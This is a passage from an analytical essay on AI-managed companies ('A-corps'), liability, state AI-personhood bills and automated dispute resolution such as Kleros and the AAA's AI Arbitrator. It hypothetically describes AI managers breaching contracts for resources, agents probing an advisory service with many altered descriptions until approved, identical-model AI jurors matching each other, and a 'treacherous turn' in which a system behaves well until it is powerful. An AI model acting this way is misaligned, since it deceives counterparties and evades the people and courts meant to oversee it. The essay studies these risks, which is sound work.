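The AI manager doesn't have to care about the retailer, or about law as such. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to take precautions just because damages would use up resources they need. The manager could therefore be like Holmes's bad man, who obeys the law only to avoid penalties.

The manager does need some other qualities, which a small change to the condition for deterrence makes clear. As before, let g be the gain from a violation, p the chance that someone proves it, q the manager's estimate that the act is a violation, F the damages and A the company's assets. Let w be how much a dollar the company loses later matters to the manager, compared with a dollar it saves now. The threat of damages then works if

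p × q × w × min(F, A) ≥ g.

The hot component saves $3,000. There is a one in ten chance that a breach is proved, damages are $50,000, and the company has $60,000 in assets. A manager that is sure the change breaches the contract and cares fully about the company's future expects to lose $5,000 in damages, so it keeps the old part. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the contract forbids the change, the expected loss falls to $2,500 and it ships the hot lamps. It also ships them if it cares only half as much about later losses, or if the company has only $20,000.

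So the scheme relaxes the demand for shared values but still requires normative competence. Arbel and colleagues say that legal incentives will work on an agent trained to give the law no weight, provided the agent learns of them. That condition is fairly easy to meet when the rule is written down. But the lamp contract didn't mention components, so a manager can learn what a court would read into it only by working out what the trade expects or by losing a case. If managers learn by losing cases, selection would gradually produce ones that read norms well, but some claims would go unpaid in the meantime.

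There is less reason for confidence about w. Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation in which readers can watch language models change their behavior as expected payoffs shift. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which models maximize expected utility as a textbook economic agent does, but they also cite doubts about whether models have stable preferences. The best model of 2024 scored only 33% better than guessing on tests of strategic economic reasoning. Newer models are far stronger, so weak reasoning is probably less of an obstacle now, but being good at economics doesn't make an agent care what happens to a company once its task is done.

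The threat of losing resources works best on an agent with a long-term goal that it can still reach. Bankruptcy frightens a human founder partly because her life goes on after it. Suppose an A-corp has $4,000 left and its manager needs $7,000 of computing power to finish its project. If the manager keeps to the contract, it will certainly fail. If it fits the hot component, it gains the missing $3,000 and finishes. When a court rules against the A-corp a year later, the company has no money and the manager has nothing left to do.

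Owners can also weaken the threat, because an owner who takes out the profits every month leaves the AI manager with little to protect. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner may pay itself all the profits and wind the company up if the manager's goals differ from its own. They suggest that sensible owners would instead pay their AI managers a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the company's money as they wish.

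### Owners behind thinly funded companies

The same move would let an owner escape liability. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), which examines whether AI systems should have legal personality, imagines a self-driving car that is a legal person. The manufacturer could then argue that the car should pay for an accident, but the car's liability would be "an empty formality" if it owned nothing. The paper adds that corporate law already struggles with people who take risks behind limited liability, the rule that owners can lose only what they invested in a company.

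Arbel and colleagues would give A-corps limited liability. They argue that this would encourage people to use the form, and that making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented deters nobody. Courts could still "pierce the veil" and reach an owner's personal assets if the company had inadequate capital, if the owner mixed its money with their own, or if the company was a cover for fraud. An owner who ordered the wrong, or who negligently built a harmful system, would also be liable.

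How well this would work depends heavily on the judge. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite, a taxi hit a man. The owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that thin funding alone did not make him personally liable. An operator could divide its agents among A-corps in the same way, although Arbel and colleagues want courts to be much less tolerant of such tactics when AI systems run the companies.

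The effect on care is the same as for any operator with few assets. In the earlier example, a more competent agent cost $2,000 a year and saved a wealthy operator $4,000. If the operator puts its agent in an A-corp that holds $10,000, the better agent saves only $400, so the operator doesn't buy it.

Liability can still reduce harm that the owner can't prevent, because a fully liable owner will stop using an agent that does more harm than it earns. If an agent earns $3,000 a year and has a 5% chance each year of doing $100,000 of damage, its expected harm is $5,000 a year, so a fully liable owner would stop using it. But an owner who can lose only the $10,000 held by a company expects to lose just $500 a year, and will keep using the agent at other people's expense. The remedy is probably to require A-corps to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance that rises with the harm they could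 do. Arbel and colleagues leave funding largely to the market, which lets a cautious retailer refuse to deal with a poorly funded company but doesn't protect a pedestrian whom the company's agent might injure.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that algorithms in control of companies would escape effective regulation and be useful mostly for crime, and he favored a ban. One of his worries was that such companies would move to wherever they were regulated least. Arbel and colleagues answer that a country can demand registration from anyone who wants access to its markets or its computing power. Like other registries, this one would do little about an agent that steals and that rents computers from a provider that doesn't check its customers.

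### Fear, betrayal and concentrated wealth

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply to three further objections. The first is that penalties work on people through fear and pain, so expecting them to work on software treats it as if it had human feelings. They answer that they are describing only behavior, and that an agent needs no fear to avoid actions that make its goal harder to reach. They note that even bacteria move away from toxins. This answers the objection as stated, but a difficulty about behavior remains. The agent's goals have to be stable and long-lasting enough for the loss of a company to frustrate them.

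Another objection is that giving an AI system money through an A-corp might hasten a "treacherous turn", in which a system that has behaved well stops doing so once it is powerful enough. Arbel and colleagues reply that a misaligned system will seek resources anyway, and that it is better for it to do so where legal authorities can monitor and confiscate them. A lawful route to wealth also makes betrayal less attractive, and other A-corps that profit from peaceful trade would have reason to resist a rogue system.

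These are good reasons to prefer A-corps to hidden accumulation, but they don't cover the worst case, a system that is waiting for the right moment to do harm. It commits no wrong while it waits, so a court has no ground for taking its money. The other A-corps are a safeguard only if they run on a different model. Arbel and colleagues mention in another context that voters could require developers to vary how they train their models, which would matter at least as much here.

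The last objection is that successful A-corps would come to own much of the economy. Without A-corps, though, the returns from automation would quite possibly go to a handful of AI companies instead. A-corps could pay taxes, which might discourage work less than taxes on people do, since AI systems may have no taste for leisure. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only as it built up a record of good conduct.

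The tax argument is reasonable. The political argument assumes that voters would still be in charge, but rich companies influence elections. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) traces how corporate rights grew in the US. Corporations began with practical powers such as owning property and going to court. The Supreme Court affirmed in 2010 that the constitutional right of free speech applies to them, and in 2014 it held that privately held corporations have a right to the free exercise of religion. If courts extended free speech rights to A-corps, AI managers could spend company money to oppose the limits that Arbel and colleagues rely on. A statute that created A-corps could try to withhold such rights from the start.

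### Personhood and company law in 2026

As of November 2026, Blycha and colleagues know of no AI system with legal personhood. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI systems personhood, declare them not conscious, or do something related, and four of the bills have passed.

| State | Measure | Status |
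|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Stops government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person | Enacted 2022 |
| North Dakota | Same | Enacted 2023 |
| Utah | Same | Enacted 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the definition of legal personhood | Signed April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny AI personhood | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026, apparently not enacted |
| Ohio | Would also bar AI from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as a company executive | Introduced 2025, pending in June 2026 |

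The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) gives the dates of the first three laws and the Oklahoma vote, and AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) gives the date for Tennessee. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, hoped to bring back some of his ideas in new bills.

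Some sponsors have moral or religious reasons. Maynard told a reporter that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, and the Ohio sponsor said that moral agency comes from being made in God's image. Both object to treating a machine as something like a human being, but an A-corp would no more do that than a shipping company does. The opposite moral worry is that an agent might one day have interests of its own, and the A-corp would then make it work for an owner who could take everything it earned. Arbel and colleagues leave that question aside.

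Sponsors also fear that companies would use AI systems as liability shells. Maynard wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", and Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports that the Ohio bill would make a system's owners or developers responsible for the harm it does. The forum post argues, however, that courts can already hold several parties liable at once, and that a ban could discourage later lawmakers from working out who should pay when a highly independent agent causes harm. The Regulatory Review's article notes that none of the measures expires or provides for review, and suggests requiring legislators to renew them after ten years. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

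These laws may affect A-corps less than they seem to. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* applies to courts as well as the legislature, so a Utah judge presumably can't declare the supplier's agent a person. In an A-corp, however, the legal person is the company, so one with a human owner and an AI manager might be lawful even in a state that denies personhood to the AI, although no court seems to have decided the point. The Ohio bill would prevent this, because an AI system that may not manage a bank account could hardly manage an A-corp.

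Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but the rules for limited liability companies (LLCs) are looser. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that existing law on business entities already lets software control a company in practice. Wyoming in 2021 and Tennessee in 2022 went further and recognized decentralized autonomous organizations, whose members can govern them through a "consensus algorithm". Arbel and colleagues see these statutes as the nearest precedent for the A-corp. However, such organizations usually run on blockchains, shared public ledgers that let users stay anonymous, while an A-corp must have a known owner.

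That difference is the part of the proposal most clearly missing from current law. Someone can form an LLC in Delaware or Wyoming without naming its owners, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the US from reporting their owners. A person could use such a company today to house an AI agent, with limited liability, little money and no public link to an owner.

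## Settling disputes between AI agents automatically

Even a retailer that knows whom to sue won't bother if the case would cost more than it could recover. A lawsuit over a $3,000 component could easily cost more than the $20,000 lamp order, and agents that make thousands of small purchases will produce many disputes of about that size. Several organizations now offer cheaper ways to settle them. Some use software to hold and release the payment, some pay strangers to vote on who is right, and some have an AI system draft a ruling for a human arbitrator.

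### Payment held by code

In an escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has done what was agreed. The third party can be a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. In the lamp sale, the retailer's agent would lock $20,000 in the program, and the supplier's agent might lock a $5,000 deposit. Neither agent could withdraw anything alone. The program would pay the supplier when it received the agreed proof of delivery.

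The program can't inspect lamps, so it relies on an outside report, which blockchain developers call an oracle. The simplest report would be the carrier's electronic record that 1,000 lamps reached the retailer's warehouse. That record would be the same whether the lamps run cool or hot, so the program releases the $20,000 and returns the deposit. Requiring a laboratory certificate would stop the payment only if somebody had thought of heat when the firms wrote the condition.

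The supplier's agent can predict the result perfectly by reading the program or running a copy beforehand. It can also find every change that the program will ignore, and because it is certain to be paid, it has no reason not to make them all.

An inspection period would help. The program could wait 14 days before paying and hold the money if the retailer's agent objected. But somebody would have to judge the objection. If an objection alone froze the payment, the retailer could complain about good lamps and offer to drop the complaint for a $1,000 discount, which a supplier short of cash would probably accept.

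Kleros, a blockchain system for resolving disputes, provides human jurors to decide them. A presentation at WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, describes a client who puts the payment for a website in escrow. When she and the designer disagree, jurors who know about web design vote in her favor, the escrow program sends her the money, and the losing side pays the jurors.

### Juries that stake money

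Anyone who owns Kleros's token can volunteer for one of its specialized courts by staking tokens, which means locking them up and accepting that they may lose some. The more tokens people stake, the more likely Kleros is to draw them as jurors. Jurors read the evidence and choose between fixed options, which in the lamp dispute might be to pay the supplier or refund the retailer.

Jurors whose votes match the final ruling share the fees, along with the tokens that the other jurors lose. According to Kleros, three settings govern the amounts: the fee per juror, the minimum stake, and a factor called alpha. Let f be the fee and d the loss for a vote that doesn't match, which is alpha times the minimum stake. If m of n jurors match the ruling, each of them receives

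(n × f + (n − m) × d) / m,

and each of the others loses d. Suppose there are three jurors, f is $10 and d is worth $20. If they agree, each earns $10. If they split two to one and the ruling stands, the two in the majority earn $25 each and the third loses $20.

Either firm can appeal to a larger jury. In Kleros's standard design, each new panel has one more than twice as many jurors as the last, so a panel of 3 grows to 7, then 15, then 31. At $10 a juror, the fees rise from $30 to $70, $150 and $310. In its analysis *Kleros 2.0*, the blockchain engineering company Nethermind expects most parties to appeal rarely because the fees climb so fast. It also describes a "lone voice of reason" effect. If two jurors side with the supplier and the third sides with the retailer, and the retailer wins on appeal, the third juror collects all $30 in first-round fees and the $40 that the other two lose.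 A juror who expects an appeal therefore has some reason to hold out against colleagues she thinks are wrong. Outsiders can also help pay for an appeal, and Nethermind's *Bonding requirements for operating the courts* compares this to a prediction market because people put money behind the side they believe.

### Whether jurors vote for the truth or for the majority

The payoff rule rewards agreement, and Kleros expects jurors to agree on the honest answer. *Guessing Is Not Judging* (Hochgürtel, 2026) traces this expectation to the game theorist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people will each win $1,000 if they meet in New York tomorrow without communicating. Many people would go to Times Square at noon, because they expect the other person to think of it. Schelling called such answers focal points. If the retailer ordered 1,000 lamps and received 900, the truth is a focal point, because every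 juror expects the others to count 900.

The hot component is harder. Suppose a juror who once worked in the lighting trade thinks it 80% likely that the change was a breach. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that the final majority will read the order literally and side with the supplier. A vote that matches the majority earns her $15 on average, and one that doesn't costs her $20. Voting for the retailer brings an average loss of $6 (0.4 × $15 − 0.6 × $20) and voting for the supplier an average gain of $1, so she votes for the supplier. Her own view of the contract plays no part in the calculation, though it might be why the firms wanted her on the jury.

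Hochgürtel argues that most disputes reaching a jury will lack an obvious answer, because parties usually settle the ones that have one. She adds that a shared prejudice or misreading can serve as a focal point just as well as the truth, and calls this a "phony focal point". Her argument about settlement seems overstated, because people also refuse to pay debts they plainly owe, whether they are bluffing or short of cash. A jury that handled only those cases would still be useful. But the lamp dispute is the kind that worries her.

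In Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, the organization replies to critics that jurors who vote without studying the evidence will lose money on average. That answers the objection that jurors may be lazy, but the juror from the lighting trade studied the evidence and still had reason to vote against it. Kleros is researching payoffs that put less of a juror's stake at risk in ambiguous cases, which should reduce how much she could lose by voting as she believes.

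The votes also have to be secret, or jurors can copy earlier ones. Hochgürtel writes that Kleros hides them until voting ends, but this apparently depends on the court. Kleros' community update *May 2026* (2026) reports that jurors in one court may have copied earlier votes because they could see them, and describes a proposal for a parallel court with sealed votes.

### Large holders and small caseloads

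Since stakes determine who serves, a rich participant can try to buy a ruling. *KIP-66*, a Kleros incentive program, reports that 31.53% of all tokens were staked in September 2025, so someone with about 16% of the tokens could have held half the stake. Random selection offers some protection. A person with 30% of the stake in a court has a 22% chance of controlling a panel of three, 13% for a panel of seven and 5% for a panel of 15. Appeals to larger panels therefore work against an attacker with a minority of the stake. If the attacker has 60%, the chances for the same panels are 65%, 71% and 79%, so an appeal helps them.

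UMA, another token-based system, lets any token holder vote instead of drawing jurors. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens held, so whoever has most of the tokens cast decides the outcome. Polymarket, a prediction market with billions of dollars in trading, sends UMA disputes over whether an event that people bet on has happened. A large token holder may also have bet on the event, and that bet could be worth far more than the reward for voting with the majority.

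Few of the disputes that reach Kleros resemble the one over the lamps. Kleros (2026) counts 508 in its court for curated lists, 235 of them in 2025, where jurors mostly decide whether an entry meets a list's written rules. Commercial and consumer cases are rarer. Kleros reports nearly 120 for Lemon, a fintech company, nearly 15 for the consumer protection office of the city of Junín, and three in a pilot with the courts of Mendoza Province in Argentina. There are too few of these cases to show how well jurors interpret the unwritten customs of a trade. Kleros is studying digital credentials that would let it choose jurors with relevant skills, who might understand those customs better.

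It has also opened a court in which AI agents serve as jurors. If several of them ran on the same model, they would match one another easily whether or not they were right, and the payoff rule would reward them all.

### Rulings that start from an AI draft

Arbitration is private judging that the parties have agreed to accept. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), the largest provider in the US, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that need no hearing. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), the AAA trained the model on more than 1,500 of its construction awards. The AI Arbitrator now also accepts two-party commercial disputes, so the two lamp firms could use it if both agreed.

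Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties consent to a preliminary decision by an AI system. The retailer would upload the order, the emails and an engineer's report on the heat. The system would summarize them, both firms could correct the summaries, and they would exchange written arguments in rounds of ten business days. A human arbitrator from the association's roster would review the summaries and the firms' comments. The system would then analyze the main issues and draft an award, which the arbitrator could revise before issuing it as her own.

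According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the firms never see the analysis or the draft. The retailer could correct a summary that gave the wrong temperature, but if the draft assumed that lamp makers routinely swap such parts, only the arbitrator could catch the mistake.

Outsiders can't easily judge the quality of the drafts. The system had produced no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). By that May, the American Arbitration Association was advertising savings of 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time, which National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) attributes to early testing. Akin's *International Arbitration* reports a more ambitious projection of 30 to 45 days for a case that usually takes 60 to 75, a time saving of 40–50%. None of these figures measure accuracy, and the association's *Designing AI for Trust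 in Dispute Resolution* mentions continuous performance scoring without giving the scores.

Travers Smith, a law firm, would like to know how often the human arbitrators confirm or overturn the drafts. That number would be useful but ambiguous, because if arbitrators almost never changed a draft, it could mean that the drafts are excellent or that the arbitrators defer to them. A better test would have other arbitrators decide the same cases without seeing the drafts. The best evidence so far that a model can do the main task is Arbel and Hoffman's experiment on hidden contract terms, in which models outperformed experienced lawyers.

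Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the association considers the tool "not suitable" for disputes with live witnesses or complicated facts. The tool could probably handle the lamp dispute, since a report can establish how hot the lamps get. But in the 30 days before a ruling, a supplier's agent that ships an order every day could send out another 30 loads of hot lamps.

Developers are also trying to connect payments between agents to arbitration. The Legal Context Protocol, which the AAA supports, ties a payment to a cryptographic fingerprint of the terms, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The parties can also name the governing law and a way of resolving disputes, as National Law Review's *AAA Launches AI Ambassador Program as Dispute Resolution Enters the Agentic Era* explains. The protocol would prove exactly what the lamp order contained, but both firms already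 agree that the order didn't mention components.

The supplier's agent would have to predict something different under each system.

| | Who fills the gap | By what standard | What the agent must predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow by code | Nobody | The coded condition | What the program checks |
| Staked jury | Token holders | Whatever each expects the final majority to choose | How strangers, some with no knowledge of the trade, will read the order |
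| AI-assisted arbitration | A human arbitrator with an AI draft | The contract, the evidence and the law | What a reasonable reading of the order implies |

### Asking before acting

People who aren't sure whether something is allowed often ask a lawyer first. An AI agent could similarly consult the technology that drafts rulings. In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding forecast of how an arbitrator might decide. It is meant for firms already facing or expecting a dispute, but a supplier's agent could in principle describe the hot component to it before buying. The forecast would be only as good as that description, so an agent that left out the temperature would get a reassuring answer.

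Blycha and colleagues would build the law into the check made before an agent acts. In their design, an agent's governing documents can include a "legal context clause", which brings in the statutes, regulations and court decisions in force at that moment. This suits questions the law has already answered, but there may be no court ruling on, for example, a lamp component that runs hotter than the one before it.

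A more ambitious idea is to create institutions with the authority to settle such questions, which agents could consult at machine speed. The institution's answer would be the ruling itself, as when a tax authority tells a company in advance how it will treat a transaction, whereas a lawyer can only predict what a court will do. Hadfield and Koh ask when agents should fill the gaps in their instructions themselves and when they should defer to humans. Consulting an institution would be a third option, useful when the human is busy or knows little about the trade.

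It would help most with an agent that wants to follow norms and can't read them. An agent that cares only about penalties would seldom ask. Suppose the change saves g, the chance of proof is p, the penalty is F, and the agent puts the chance that the change is a breach at q. Without advice it would go ahead. If it asks, it keeps g when the answer is yes and drops the change when the answer is no. Asking is worth the fee only if

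q × (p × F − g) ≥ fee.

For the hot component, the agent's gain g is $3,000. If the chance p that a breach is penalized is 0.1 and the chance q that the change is a breach is 0.2, a $50,000 penalty makes the advice worth $400 to the agent. A $30,000 penalty makes it worth nothing, because even an agent certain that the change was a breach would gain as much as it expected to lose. So an institution that agents can consult can tell them what the norm is, but their motive to ask has to come from somewhere else. If the institution records its answers, a refusal would also make a later violation easier to prove, which gives such an agent another reason not to ask.

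Agents could also abuse the service. A supplier's agent might submit fifty slightly different descriptions of the component until one got a yes. The institution would have to link these questions and hold the supplier to the facts it had given.

### What courts will enforce

An escrow program can carry out a ruling without a court, as long as it holds enough money. If the hot lamps cause $50,000 of damage and the program holds $20,000, the retailer needs a court to recover the remaining $30,000. The supplier may also go to court to get its money back if it thinks the jurors were wrong.

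Arbitral awards have the advantage that more than 170 jurisdictions recognize and enforce them under the New York Convention of 1958, and a court can set an award aside if, for example, the process was unfair. Kleros says its process fits this framework. Hochgürtel disagrees, and would disagree even if the jurors always got the answer right. In her view, an arbitrator looks for the best-justified answer, debates it with colleagues and gives reasons, while a Kleros juror tries to guess how others will vote.

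Her distinction describes the incentives well, but a judge might care less about the jurors' motives than about whether both firms agreed to the process and had a fair chance to present their case. Wolters Kluwer's *Decentralised Justice and the New York Convention* favors a hybrid that adds the procedural guarantees of ordinary arbitration. For instance, a human arbitrator could treat the jurors' vote as advice and issue a reasoned award. Without something like that, the winner might have to bring an ordinary lawsuit and argue that the loser had promised by contract to accept the vote. In *Decentralised Justice*, Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026) don't regard such systems as a substitute for courts.

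A government can also give a private ruling legal force by regulation. Argentina's consumer protection authority decided in August 2025 that approved private bodies may act as ombudsmen for companies that opt in, and that a ruling becomes binding once the consumer accepts it. Kleros, which hopes to benefit, compares the effect to a court decision's. The consumer sees the ruling before agreeing to it, a protection that a firm doesn't have when its agent has accepted an arbitration clause.

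The AAA's process raises fewer doubts because a human arbitrator issues the award. An award that no person had reviewed would be much easier to challenge. Other institutions seem to be taking the AAA's approach. A forthcoming protocol from the International Chamber of Commerce will leave the decision with the arbitrator, according to *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority* (Bolado, 2026).

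These rulings bind only those who agreed to the process. A family whose curtains catch fire can still sue, whatever a jury decided in the retailer's dispute. But if the ruling leads the program to pay a thinly funded supplier, and the supplier's owners withdraw the money, a family that wins in court a year later may find nothing left to collect.

### Whether quick rulings can replace competence

One argument against the need for normative competence is that fast, cheap adjudication could replace it. Agents would do whatever their contracts allowed, the injured side would complain, and an expert would work out what the contract implied. Such a system would make violations easier to deter. The chance p that a violation leads to a penalty is the product of three chances: that the retailer notices the problem, that it complains, and that it wins. Suppose the retailer notices the heat 30% of the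 time, complains in 20% of those cases because lawsuits are expensive, and wins half of its complaints. Then p is 3%, and deterring an agent that knows the change is a breach takes a $100,000 penalty. If complaints are free and the adjudicator never errs, the retailer complains and wins whenever it notices the heat, so p is 30% and a $10,000 penalty is enough.

But even a perfect adjudicator can't raise p above 30%, because people can only dispute the hot lamps they notice. If the agent puts q at 0.2, the penalty still has to be $50,000.

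The retailer's agent also has to recognize that heat is something to complain about. If it can't tell a serious defect from a trivial one, it may complain about everything, and low fees encourage that. If a successful complaint brings $500 and the loser pays the jurors' $30, complaining is worthwhile whenever the chance of winning is above 6%. Suppliers would receive many weak complaints and might pay small sums to settle them.

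Settlement could also become harder. Hadfield and Koh point out that people who bargain through an agent often do better with one that is less eager to reach a deal, and that operators can choose an AI agent's preferences fairly freely. Each firm may therefore deploy a stubborn agent. Two stubborn agents will take more disputes to the jurors, and fees will use up some of the disputed money.

Rulings that give reasons can make agents more competent over time. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it knew the norm. An award that explains why a supplier may not install a noticeably hotter part gives other agents similar guidance, if someone publishes it. But arbitration is usually private, and a Kleros vote to refund the retailer doesn't show whether the jurors objected to the heat, the secrecy or the late delivery.

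Some settlements benefit both sides but harm people outside the dispute. Suppose the retailer's agent does notice the heat, and the supplier's agent offers $1,500 to settle. The supplier keeps half of its $3,000 saving, the retailer makes an extra $1,500, and the lamps go on sale. If one lamp in a hundred does $500 of damage in a customer's home, customers lose $5,000 in total, but neither agent has any reason to tell an adjudicator.
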